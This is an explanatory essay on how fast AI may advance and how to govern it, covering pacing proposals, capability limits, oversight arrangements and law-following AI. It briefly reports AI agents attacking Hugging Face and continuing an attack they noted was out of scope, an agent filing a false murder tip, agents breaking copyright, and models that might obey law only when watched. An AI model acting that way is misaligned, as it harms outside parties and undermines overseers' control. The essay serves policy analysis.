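The attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI companies should slow down. A slower pace would give legislatures and courts more time to respond. How much they need that time depends on how fast AI will change the world outside the laboratories, and forecasters disagree widely about that.

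### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to produce a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten. They argue that human research effort grows by about 4% a year worldwide, while AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work, could grow about 25-fold a year. The 25-fold figure comes from two trends: each year, companies have roughly 2.5 times as much computing power for running models, and better methods let them do about ten times as much with the same amount.

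While AI contributes only a little research, even 25-fold annual growth hardly changes the total. But suppose AI and people each contribute 1 unit. A year later, people contribute 1.04 and AI contributes 25, so the total has grown 13-fold instead of by 4%. Discoveries may grow less than effort, because experiments take time and researchers tend to find the easy results first. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than drug development. However, their forecast needs only a tenfold speed-up, which leaves a lot of room for such losses if the trends last.

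"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates a tenfold speedup by compressing the history of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real deliberations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have taken a quite different and far riskier course.

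MacAskill and Moorhouse worry because people would still think at their usual speed. If thinking and negotiating sped up as much as events did, the crisis would just end sooner. They compare the mismatch to a century with all its actual technology in which everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Their worry applies the premise about response time to a whole civilisation.

### Adoption at the speed of organisations

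The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a very different forecast a month later in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and the slow process of organisations learning to use them. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals are even slower, with good reason. A widely used program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it.

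If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will discover most errors while the technology is still spreading, and legislatures will have years to write rules. The two researchers therefore prefer policies that help society absorb and repair harm over policies that restrict AI development.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts much faster change, replied that doctors, lawyers and programmers were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their employers to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that occasional use is a poor measure of how deeply a technology has changed an organisation. In a joint article published in November 2025, the two sides agreed that AI had so far been a normal technology, but that a system able to do nearly everything people can do would not be.

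The evidence from 2026 is mostly about invention, which has sped up. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities useful in AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei observes that models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the leading developers' code. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept most of this because their argument depends mainly on slow adoption.

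The attack on Hugging Face fits their argument less well. Most of the agents ran on a research model that no customer had adopted or ever would, so customers' caution protected nobody. Customers' caution also does not slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Only a handful of AI companies need to adopt it, and they have strong reasons to hurry. Each forecast may be right about a different setting. A health ministry may have ten years to work out how hospitals should use AI, while the companies that build it change their methods every few months.

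### Amodei's two essays

In the same essay, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing AI development for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Employees of the leading AI companies had already published an open letter in July about the pace of development.

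People have proposed pausing AI since 2023, but Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Trying to learn about alignment from the models of 2023 was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are capable enough that researchers can learn from their misbehavior, so he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. Waiting to regulate can be justified by what people learn in the meantime, and the same reasoning supports delaying AI development if people learn enough during the delay.

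Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, similar to the access some bank supervisors have inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The steps can happen in a different order, and Amodei expects some to be much harder than others.

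Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes five principles for American legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises what they would require of companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
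- **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed outsiders test the models, and can block internal training as well as release.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders work inside the company with employee-like access.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** The company waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing.** Above certain levels of capability, the company may not train or deploy a model unless safety and security have improved to match.

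The rule about internal use would fill a real gap, since OpenAI never planned to sell the model behind most of the attack.

The speed limit is the most original of the five. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the details: a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work.

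When each AI model helps to build the next, a waiting period sets a minimum time per generation. A 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. The rule has little effect while a generation takes a year to build, but its effect grows as building gets faster. This is an advantage because nobody has to predict when the acceleration will come. If AI cut the building time to 30 days, a 14-day wait would stretch each generation to 44 days, and a 90-day wait to 120. These totals apply only if all work on the next model stops during the wait. People and older models could continue that work, so the actual delay would be shorter.

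The wait must also be long enough for someone to notice a problem. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to act on the first sign that its agents were reaching the internet, and Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip. A 14-day wait would have been too short in both cases, a 60-day wait long enough only for OpenAI, and a 90-day wait long enough for both.

Anthropic is giving up more with its other steps. It has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and is moving over 100 more technical staff, including some senior ones, to alignment, security and safeguards. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

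### Measuring what to slow

Nobody can enforce a limit on capability without a way of measuring it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training, and lower is better. As the model reads a passage, it assigns a probability, p, to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p for the tokens that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the right token a probability of ¼, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among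 four equally likely tokens.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index combining many ability tests.

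| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Companies could also cheat by raising a model's perplexity without making it much less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because −ln p has no upper limit as p approaches zero. A developer could do this less obviously by making tokens that contain a Z very unlikely instead of impossible. If one token in 100 contains a Z, and the developer lowers the probability of those tokens from ¼ to one in a billion, the loss rises by 0.01 × (20.72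 − 1.39), or about 0.19. Perplexity then rises by about a fifth, from 4 to about 4.85, though the model has lost almost nothing of value. Auditors who read the training data and code would probably catch this, but Larsen and colleagues doubt that everyone would agree on what counts as cheating when a company changes its training method for some other reason.

Kaplan also objects that limiting only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could make models more likely to depart from what people intend. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on loss is therefore another proxy goal, and companies would have good reason to look for ways to advance their models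 that it doesn't cover.

Kaplan would therefore also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Four measures are harder to cheat than one, but each of the added measures has its own gaps, and a regulator has to decide what to do when the measures conflict.

Larsen and colleagues would accept even Pachocki's limit by itself, provided that a reasonable outsider judged compliance, because people could amend the limit as they found tricks for getting around it. They are more worried about "overhang", in which companies keep discovering better training methods that they cannot fully use while the limit lasts. If someone stole the methods, or the limit ended, capabilities would jump, and regulators used to the slower pace would have to deal with several improvements at once. They therefore want to restrict research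 on training methods as well, although this research would be harder to observe than a big training run.

### Who checks, and what binds

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Outsiders cannot collect these figures, so they have to rely on people with access.

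METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how far such access currently goes. METR examined confidential evidence and could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to say so. Anthropic explained that the redacted information could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable concern, because publishing such information would defeat the purpose of pacing. But the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's judgement, even though much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

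*Who Can Say No?* points out that embedded evaluators also lack the power to stop anything, since they can look and warn but the companies decide. It counts a power to stop as real only once somebody has used or tested it, and it asks companies to publish how long they take to build a model and how long to check one. If a company built a model every two months and needed three months to check each, then after a year it would have built six and checked four. Even people who knew nothing about the models could see from the backlog that checking had fallen behind.

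The American government answered Amodei's first essay with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

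The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If those warnings had reached an independent board committee, it might have taken them more seriously.

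None of these arrangements has legal force. Anthropic can end its 14-day wait whenever it likes, Pachocki's limits are a suggestion, and Amodei's five principles are not yet a bill. Two members of the House published draft legislation in June that would require outside audits and incident reports, according to EY, but they said they wanted to avoid an approach "that would slow innovation."

### Whose interests a slower race serves

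White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that rival executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, though Hassabis wanted to revise some details. Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported independent evaluators but insisted that a handful of entities must not control the technology.

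Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous, but he does not want Amodei to set its pace, because Anthropic is winning it. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and a slower race tends to preserve the leader's advantage. Amodei answers that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, although he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this influence does not justify the added speed if even the best company's practices are inadequate.

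Two of Amodei's proposals weaken Karpf's objection. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he does not want compliance with the new rules to protect companies from lawsuits. A company mainly seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for either. On the other hand, Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the second essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors do not seem to have expected large losses. A waiting period could be a good idea even if it serves the company's interests, but self-interest is a good reason to have someone else set its length and check whether the company has kept to it.

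China is a harder problem. A spokesman for its foreign ministry called the September proposal fearmongering and said the country had no plans to slow down. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If they delayed each new generation by 90 days and Chinese developers did not, two delays could use up a six-month lead. Amodei replies that export controls can slow China and that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which may help in an emergency but does not slow development.

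Rivals have accepted inspection before. *Who Can Say No?* notes that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. A better training method would be harder for inspectors to find than a missile, because it may be a few pages of code. Large data centres are easier to find, so an agreement about computing power would probably be easier to verify than one about research.

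Häggström objects that the measures are far too weak. He supposes that people lose control of AI after six more generations. Anthropic's wait of 14 days per generation would then gain them 84 days, and the legally required wait that Amodei proposes would gain 360 to 540 days. Häggström wants companies to stop at once, whatever their competitors do, because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world has an unconditional duty to try to avoid it. Amodei considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *Who Can Say No?* adds that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and leave the world no safer.

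Häggström acknowledges that the six generations are a guess, but his arithmetic also shows how little such waits would help legislatures. Even the longest would have to be repeated six times to match the 17 months Congress took to repeal its unpopular Medicare law, and more than a dozen times to match the 39 months the EU took to bring the AI Act into force.

### Nineteen days in June

A government can move much faster when it does not need to pass a law. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. PPC Land reports that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days, which the signed version cut to 30 after the industry objected. Fortune (2026) describes the earlier draft as a voluntary collaboration and reports that Trump declined to sign it in May because he did not want to "get in the way"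 of America's lead over China.

Ten days after he signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

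Congress designed export controls for national security, where delay can be dangerous. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department from the ordinary duties to publish a draft rule, invite comments and explain the result. It also closes the usual route for companies to challenge agencies in court. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or exceeds the department's powers, but a court would rarely reach a final judgment within 19 days.

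The department took models out of use in one step, which neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had done with Grok. Some of the harm from acting so quickly falls on other developers. Traders have known since September 2010 how extreme a price must be before an exchange will cancel a trade, but a developer that does not know why the government objected to a rival's model cannot tell what to change in its own. An order without published reasons also cannot work like a precedent, because later officials and judges have no reasoning to follow, distinguish or overrule.

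Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI. Some secrecy is sensible if disclosure could help criminals copy a method of attack. But Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman to Trump's supporters, and if officials will not explain how they judge models, they cannot easily show that they treat his company like any other.

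The order's effects were mostly temporary. Customers went without two models for 19 days, and Anthropic lost income. Leaving a truly dangerous model in use for the same period could have done much more harm. That is a strong reason to let officials act before they finish investigating, but they should still publish what they can once the immediate danger has passed.

### Slower development, equally fast systems

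Even if all the proposals succeeded and nobody released a more capable model for two years, the systems already in use would still act within seconds. Knight Capital lost $460 million because of a function it had stopped using nine years earlier, and Robodebt needed no maths more advanced than division. X could have flooded its network with sexualised images without any further improvement to Grok. Slower development would not have given anyone more time to stop these systems once they had started.

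Slowing AI development would give rules longer to take effect before they went out of date. After the 2010 flash crash, exchanges needed 35 months to apply the "limit up-limit down" price bands to the first stocks. The bands were still useful because trading in 2013 resembled trading in 2010. A rule about AI agents that took as long would probably apply to systems very different from the ones regulators had studied. Evaluators could also use a waiting period to find out how a model behaves before it gets access to anything important. This would reduce the number of fast accidents, though any that still happened would be just as fast.

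The equation for delayed corrections gives a rough estimate of how much AI would have to slow for rule-makers to keep up. If an error grows on its own at rate g, people reacting to information of age τ can control it only if gτ is below 1. If the harm from AI grew in step with AI research effort, at MacAskill and Moorhouse's rate of 25-fold a year, g would be ln 25, or about 3.2 per year, and institutions would have to respond within about 3.7 months. An institution that took 39 months, as the EU did with the AI Act, could keep control only if growth fell to about 36% a year. Nobody has shown that harm grows nearly as fast as research effort, and it very likely grows more slowly. Even so, a wait of 14 or even 90 days would fall far short of closing the gap between 25-fold and 36% annual growth unless institutions also learned to respond much faster.

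## AI systems that interpret and follow the law

When a contract or statute leaves something out, a court usually fills the gap after somebody has been harmed and has sued. Some lawyers and computer scientists want AI systems to notice and fill some of the gaps in their own instructions before acting. Institutions would then have far fewer errors to correct of the kind that existing law already covers.

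The false murder tip in Philadelphia came from such a gap, because Claude's instructions did not rule out submitting forms. An office temp with the same instructions would have known they didn't allow her to invent evidence for the police.

### Contracts and reward functions

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why the temp would know. Economists call a contract complete if it covers every situation that could arise. Hardly anyone can write one, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money, and some of what matters cannot be proved in court. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People sign such contracts because they expect courts and custom to supply implied terms, which bind both sides without being written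 down. They may also leave a gap on purpose and renegotiate when they know more, as the person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does at each review.

A reward function, the formula that scores a machine's behaviour during training, has similar gaps but no court or custom to fill them. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from earlier research, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learns its route in an empty room, but when it starts work, a vase is in the way. The reward includes no penalty for breaking the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A removal worker paid by the box would walk round it, even if her contract didn't mention vases, because she would expect to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed if she broke it.

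Penalising the robot for any disturbance to its surroundings would sometimes be wrong too. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody would mind a broken vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want the machine to predict which actions the people around it would condemn, and to count that condemnation against them, rather than rely on a stored list of values. Machines were poor at such predictions in 2018. Language models are now much better at them, but do not always act on what they predict.

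### One instruction, three readings

Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, imagines asking ChatGPT to book a room at the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on 30 May 2027, the day the town hosts the Indianapolis 500 motor race. The best hotel with an available room charges $1,000, but an equally good hotel in neighbouring Indianapolis is much cheaper.

If the agent reads the instruction literally, it books the $1,000 room. The instruction doesn't rule out hacking the hotel's booking system to get a lower price.

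Reading implied terms into the instruction rules out the hacking. Under American agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, an agent may do what she can reasonably infer her client wants, given circumstances such as what the client has paid for hotels before. But she generally cannot disobey a clear instruction because she thinks something else would be better for the client. Implied terms therefore don't entitle ChatGPT to book the hotel in Indianapolis, and they may not settle whether $1,000 is acceptable.

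Under agency law, an agent who should realise that her instructions have conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act until she has asked for clarification. A question such as "Are you going to the race?" would probably be enough.

If the agent asks the user before booking a room, someone else may take the room while it waits for an answer. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she would not want a $1,000 room, and the booking is non-refundable. Booking immediately would then waste $300 on average. If waiting carries a 10% chance of losing the room, and losing it would be as bad for her as losing $500, the expected loss from waiting is $50, so the agent should ask first. If she can cancel for free, it should book the room and ask afterwards.

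Boeglin notes that ChatGPT already asks permission before taking consequential actions, but he doubts that this can continue if assistants are to become really useful. An agent that makes thousands of decisions an hour cannot ask about each one. Implied terms help by settling the easy questions, so people have to deal only with the ambiguous ones.

### From research programme to legal duty

Legal alignment means designing AI systems to follow the law and to use legal methods of interpretation when their instructions don't settle what to do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* describes three research directions. The first uses the content of the law, so that an agent building a website respects copyright as a human designer must, whether or not the statute applies to machines. The second uses lawyers' methods. Suppose a system is instructed to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to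 work out from public information who runs an anonymous account. The system could compare the request with earlier cases and consider the purpose of the privacy instruction. The third uses legal relationships as a model for the AI's role. An assistant that handles someone's money could follow the rules for human agents, which require them to stay within their authority and avoid conflicts of interest.

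Boeglin wants developers to start from law when they decide how AI should behave. He complains that they usually treat law as a way to identify misconduct after it happens, when it could also teach a system how to behave. Courts have spent centuries working out whom a human agent serves, how she should interpret what she is told and what she must refuse to do. An AI system can learn from those answers even where no law binds it. For example, if Google's Gemini negotiated a hotel booking, it could take a commission, but it could not choose a worse deal for the customer because the commission was higher.

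*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes legislation that would impose legal duties directly on AI agents. In high-stakes settings such as government, developers would also have to build agents that refuse to break important laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The paper calls agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating statutes into code, but this worked only for a few simple rules. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that models can now read the statutes themselves.

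The case for law-following AI is strongest for governments, because suing officials after they break the law often achieves little. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) gives reasons including legal immunity, the prospect of pardons, and damages that come out of public funds. Fear of prison or disgrace may still restrain human officials, but it wouldn't restrain an AI agent that simply does what its superiors want.

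In the Robodebt case, government lawyers warned in 2014 that income averaging might be unlawful, and their superiors went ahead anyway. If the department had relied on a law-following AI agent to send the bills, the agent might have raised the same objection and refused to continue, which is harder to ignore than a memorandum. But officials misled the Ombudsman about the legal position, and they could also have misled an AI agent. The agent would have needed access to the original legal advice, or permission to ask someone independent.

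### Precedent as training data

Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025) takes the analogy between law and AI further by comparing how judges decide cases with how language models answer requests. A judge with a new case looks for a pattern in earlier decisions and extends it. If several extensions fit equally well, she chooses between them by appealing to justice or good policy, and later judges can draw on her decision. A language model similarly finds patterns in its training data and extends them to new requests. Where several answers would fit, developers try to steer the choice with principles such as fairness.

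The comparison is illuminating, but it leaves out how courts correct themselves. Precedents have ranks and dates, so one supreme court judgment can displace a thousand earlier ones overnight. A model trained on all of them may still give the earlier ones more weight. A language model trained in 1953 on every American judgment would have correctly predicted that segregated schools were lawful. After *Brown v. Board of Education*, it might have kept predicting this until someone retrained it or gave it the new decision. Current models can search for recent law, which largely solves this problem when they do search.

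A model's reasons are harder to review than a judge's. A judge publishes her reasons, and an appeal court can reject them. A model can also state reasons, but *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that current methods often fail to capture what actually produced its answer. A model's answer to one user also doesn't bind its answer to the next, so a user who wins an argument with it changes nothing for anyone else. Much the same happened with Robodebt, where people won appeals at the tribunal without changing how the scheme treated others.

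### Do models obey the law?

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested whether AI agents respect copyright while doing ordinary office work. The test used 100 photographs that anyone may use, taken from the US National Park Service, and 100 similar ones from a commercial picture library. An agent had to choose a picture for a company's web page, for merchandise such as T-shirts, or for a presentation to investors. The pictures looked equally suitable, and the agent always had a lawful option, which it could identify by opening the copyright notice that came with each picture.

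The researchers worded each request in four ways. One version didn't mention copyright, another told the agent to respect it, a third was urgent, and the last was urgent and told the agent not to worry about licences. They ran each of 11 models 240 times on every combination of task and wording, and gave equivalent tasks to 176 people without legal training. This table shows how often some of them chose a copyrighted picture, averaged over the three tasks.

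| | Neutral | Told to respect copyright | Urgent | Urgent, told not to worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36% | 2% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38% | 11% | 40% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 43% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | 25% | 54% | 66% |

Half the pictures were under copyright, so choosing at random would break the law about 50% of the time. With the neutral wording, Llama 4 Scout did no better than that, and the other two models did only a little better. The people weren't much more careful until someone reminded them. (The human figures are rough, since 176 people spread over 12 combinations come to about 15 each.)

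Hui and colleagues then examined 100 of the violations by three models. In about 45, the agent never opened the copyright notice. In about 25, it opened the notice but used the picture anyway, sometimes because it assumed, as a new employee might, that the user had already paid for anything in the project folder. The agent recognised the legal risk and put the user's wishes first in only about ten.

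All seven closed models, which people can use only through their developers, broke the law less often when the user dismissed licences than when nobody mentioned them. The mention of licences may have prompted them to check. The four models with downloadable weights did worse. Indifference to copyright alone would explain a rate of 50% but not Llama's 66%.

These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. The reminder cut violations by at least half in all 11 models, which suggests that a company could make a simple improvement by adding it to every request. At Claude's rate of 11%, though, a million choices would still include 110,000 violations. Longer tasks give agents more opportunities to go wrong, and researchers have been slow to test them. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which checks whether agents break EU law when they receive harmless requests, does not yet cover tasks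 with several steps.

### The companies' own constitutions

Many of the rules that shape AI systems come from their developers. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has a Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. These documents work somewhat like private legal systems. In Hart's terms, they contain primary rules, which govern conduct, and are subject to secondary rules, which give the company the power to change and interpret them.

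The companies can therefore make changes quickly, without a legislature's approval. Anthropic published its first constitution in May 2023 and a new one in January 2026. OpenAI published its Model Spec in 2024, revised it in 2025, and reorganised it on 29 October 2026, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

AI developers, like legislatures, have also had to deal with conflicting rules. Claude's first constitution drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* criticises it for giving little guidance on what to do when its values clashed. The new version is meant to fix this. The Model Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command", but hard questions remain about which rule should take precedence.

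Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to accept correction. In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, partly because the company may have made mistakes in training it. OpenAI's October revision makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. These policies are encouraging for anyone who relies on revision, because revising the rules would be pointless if the model resisted changes to its goals. But they mainly protect each company's ability to correct its own model, and outsiders who want a change still have to persuade the company.

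Outsiders have little formal power to change the rules that AI companies write for their models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both experimented with asking the public what the rules should be, but neither has to follow the answers. A customer who thinks a rule is wrong can complain or switch to a competitor, but someone whose photograph another person has altered with a chatbot may not be a customer. She can sue the company if it has broken the law, but no independent body hears appeals about what Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec should say. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* proposes giving outside researchers the more modest right to see the version of the rules and instructions that a company actually uses.

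Democratic law has a better claim to govern everyone than a company's rules for its AI do, because the people the law affects can vote for those who make it. That is a good reason to let the law override those rules. But company rules also cover much that the law doesn't, such as rudeness and flattery, and few people would want Parliament to legislate on those.

### Inconsistent and unjust laws

Law gives a machine a way to tell which decision is in force and who can change it. No numerical goal could have given Ana, Ben and Chloe that. Law doesn't make people's preferences consistent, so the three neighbours could still pass an ordinance for the garden this year and one for the car park the next. Lawyers also have methods for resolving conflicts between rules, such as following the higher court's ruling or the more specific statute.

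Boeglin thinks inconsistency in the law obscures its general purposes more than its application to particular cases. He notes that American appeal courts uphold over 90% of the trial court decisions they review, which he takes as a sign of agreement among lawyers. This figure probably exaggerates the agreement, because appeal courts defer to trial judges on many questions.

Unjust laws are a more serious problem. In Louisiana in 1892, a ticket machine that followed the law would have enforced segregation against Homer Plessy. If machines had controlled the carriage doors, he could not have sat in the whites-only carriage and brought a test case. People often expose bad laws by breaking them, so *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* calls the possibility of resisting law a useful feature and says a well-designed system would not obey laws that support slavery or genocide.

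Someone then has to decide which laws are bad enough to disobey. Leaving this to the AI system would give it much of the discretion that legal alignment was meant to limit. International human rights law might supply a standard, though countries disagree about what it requires. Requiring AI systems to obey only core constitutional and criminal law would avoid many dilemmas but not the worst ones, since until 1865 the American Constitution required states to return people who had escaped from slavery.

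Boeglin replies that if the law is unjust, people should reform it for everyone, and that any other set of values would be harder to justify to the public. The alternatives do have problems, but human officials and citizens can refuse to carry out an unjust law while reform is under way, and their refusal sometimes brings about that reform. If machines replace them, the law will need to preserve some other way to resist.

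### Knowing the rule and acting on it

A model can explain a law accurately and still break it. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its test, then continued. Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that alignment research undermines the assumption that developers can build in lasting legal compliance. A model might obey the law during tests but break it when it sees no sign of monitoring.

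Hart distinguished people who accept a law as a standard for their own conduct from those who only want to avoid punishment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* suggests designing AI systems to resemble the first group, which would make them less likely to look for loopholes. Nobody yet knows how to verify that a system accepts the law in this way, and a high score on a legal test can become a proxy goal.

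There are too many laws for perfect compliance, so Boeglin suggests that AI could concentrate on those that carry serious penalties and that officials regularly enforce. Many sensible people do this, but it would give the least protection to people whom officials already neglect. A system using this test in December 2025 might have given little weight to the laws that protected the women in Grok's pictures.

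In the discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an early essay on the idea, one participant argued that law adds nothing, because an AI system that follows human preferences would already obey any good law. The reply was that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that simply pursue their goals. The reply seems right as long as nobody can be sure that a system has learned human preferences correctly, because outsiders can check its conduct against a published statute more easily than against its developer's idea of what people want.

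Developers can also add filters that block plainly illegal actions, so they don't have to rely on the model's own motives. Courts can still make companies pay for the harm their agents do, and O'Keefe and colleagues present law-following design as an addition to this liability.

### The same misreading in every copy

Suppose 1,000 lawyers advise clients on a new statute, and each has an independent 5% chance of misreading it. About 50 will misread it, and the other 950 can point out the mistake. If all 1,000 clients instead ask the same AI model, which also has a 5% chance of misreading the statute and gives everyone the same answer, the average number of wrong answers is still 50, but there is a 5% chance that every client gets the wrong answer at once.

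If everyone relies on the same AI model to interpret the law, nobody may notice when it misreads a law, because the error looks like a consensus. Courts learn from disagreement, since each side in a lawsuit has a reason to find the weakness in the other's reading. Gennaioli and Shleifer's result, that biased judges gradually make the law more precise, also depends on the judges having different biases. If a government department, the person it bills and her lawyer all use the same model, the case that would have exposed the mistake may never start.

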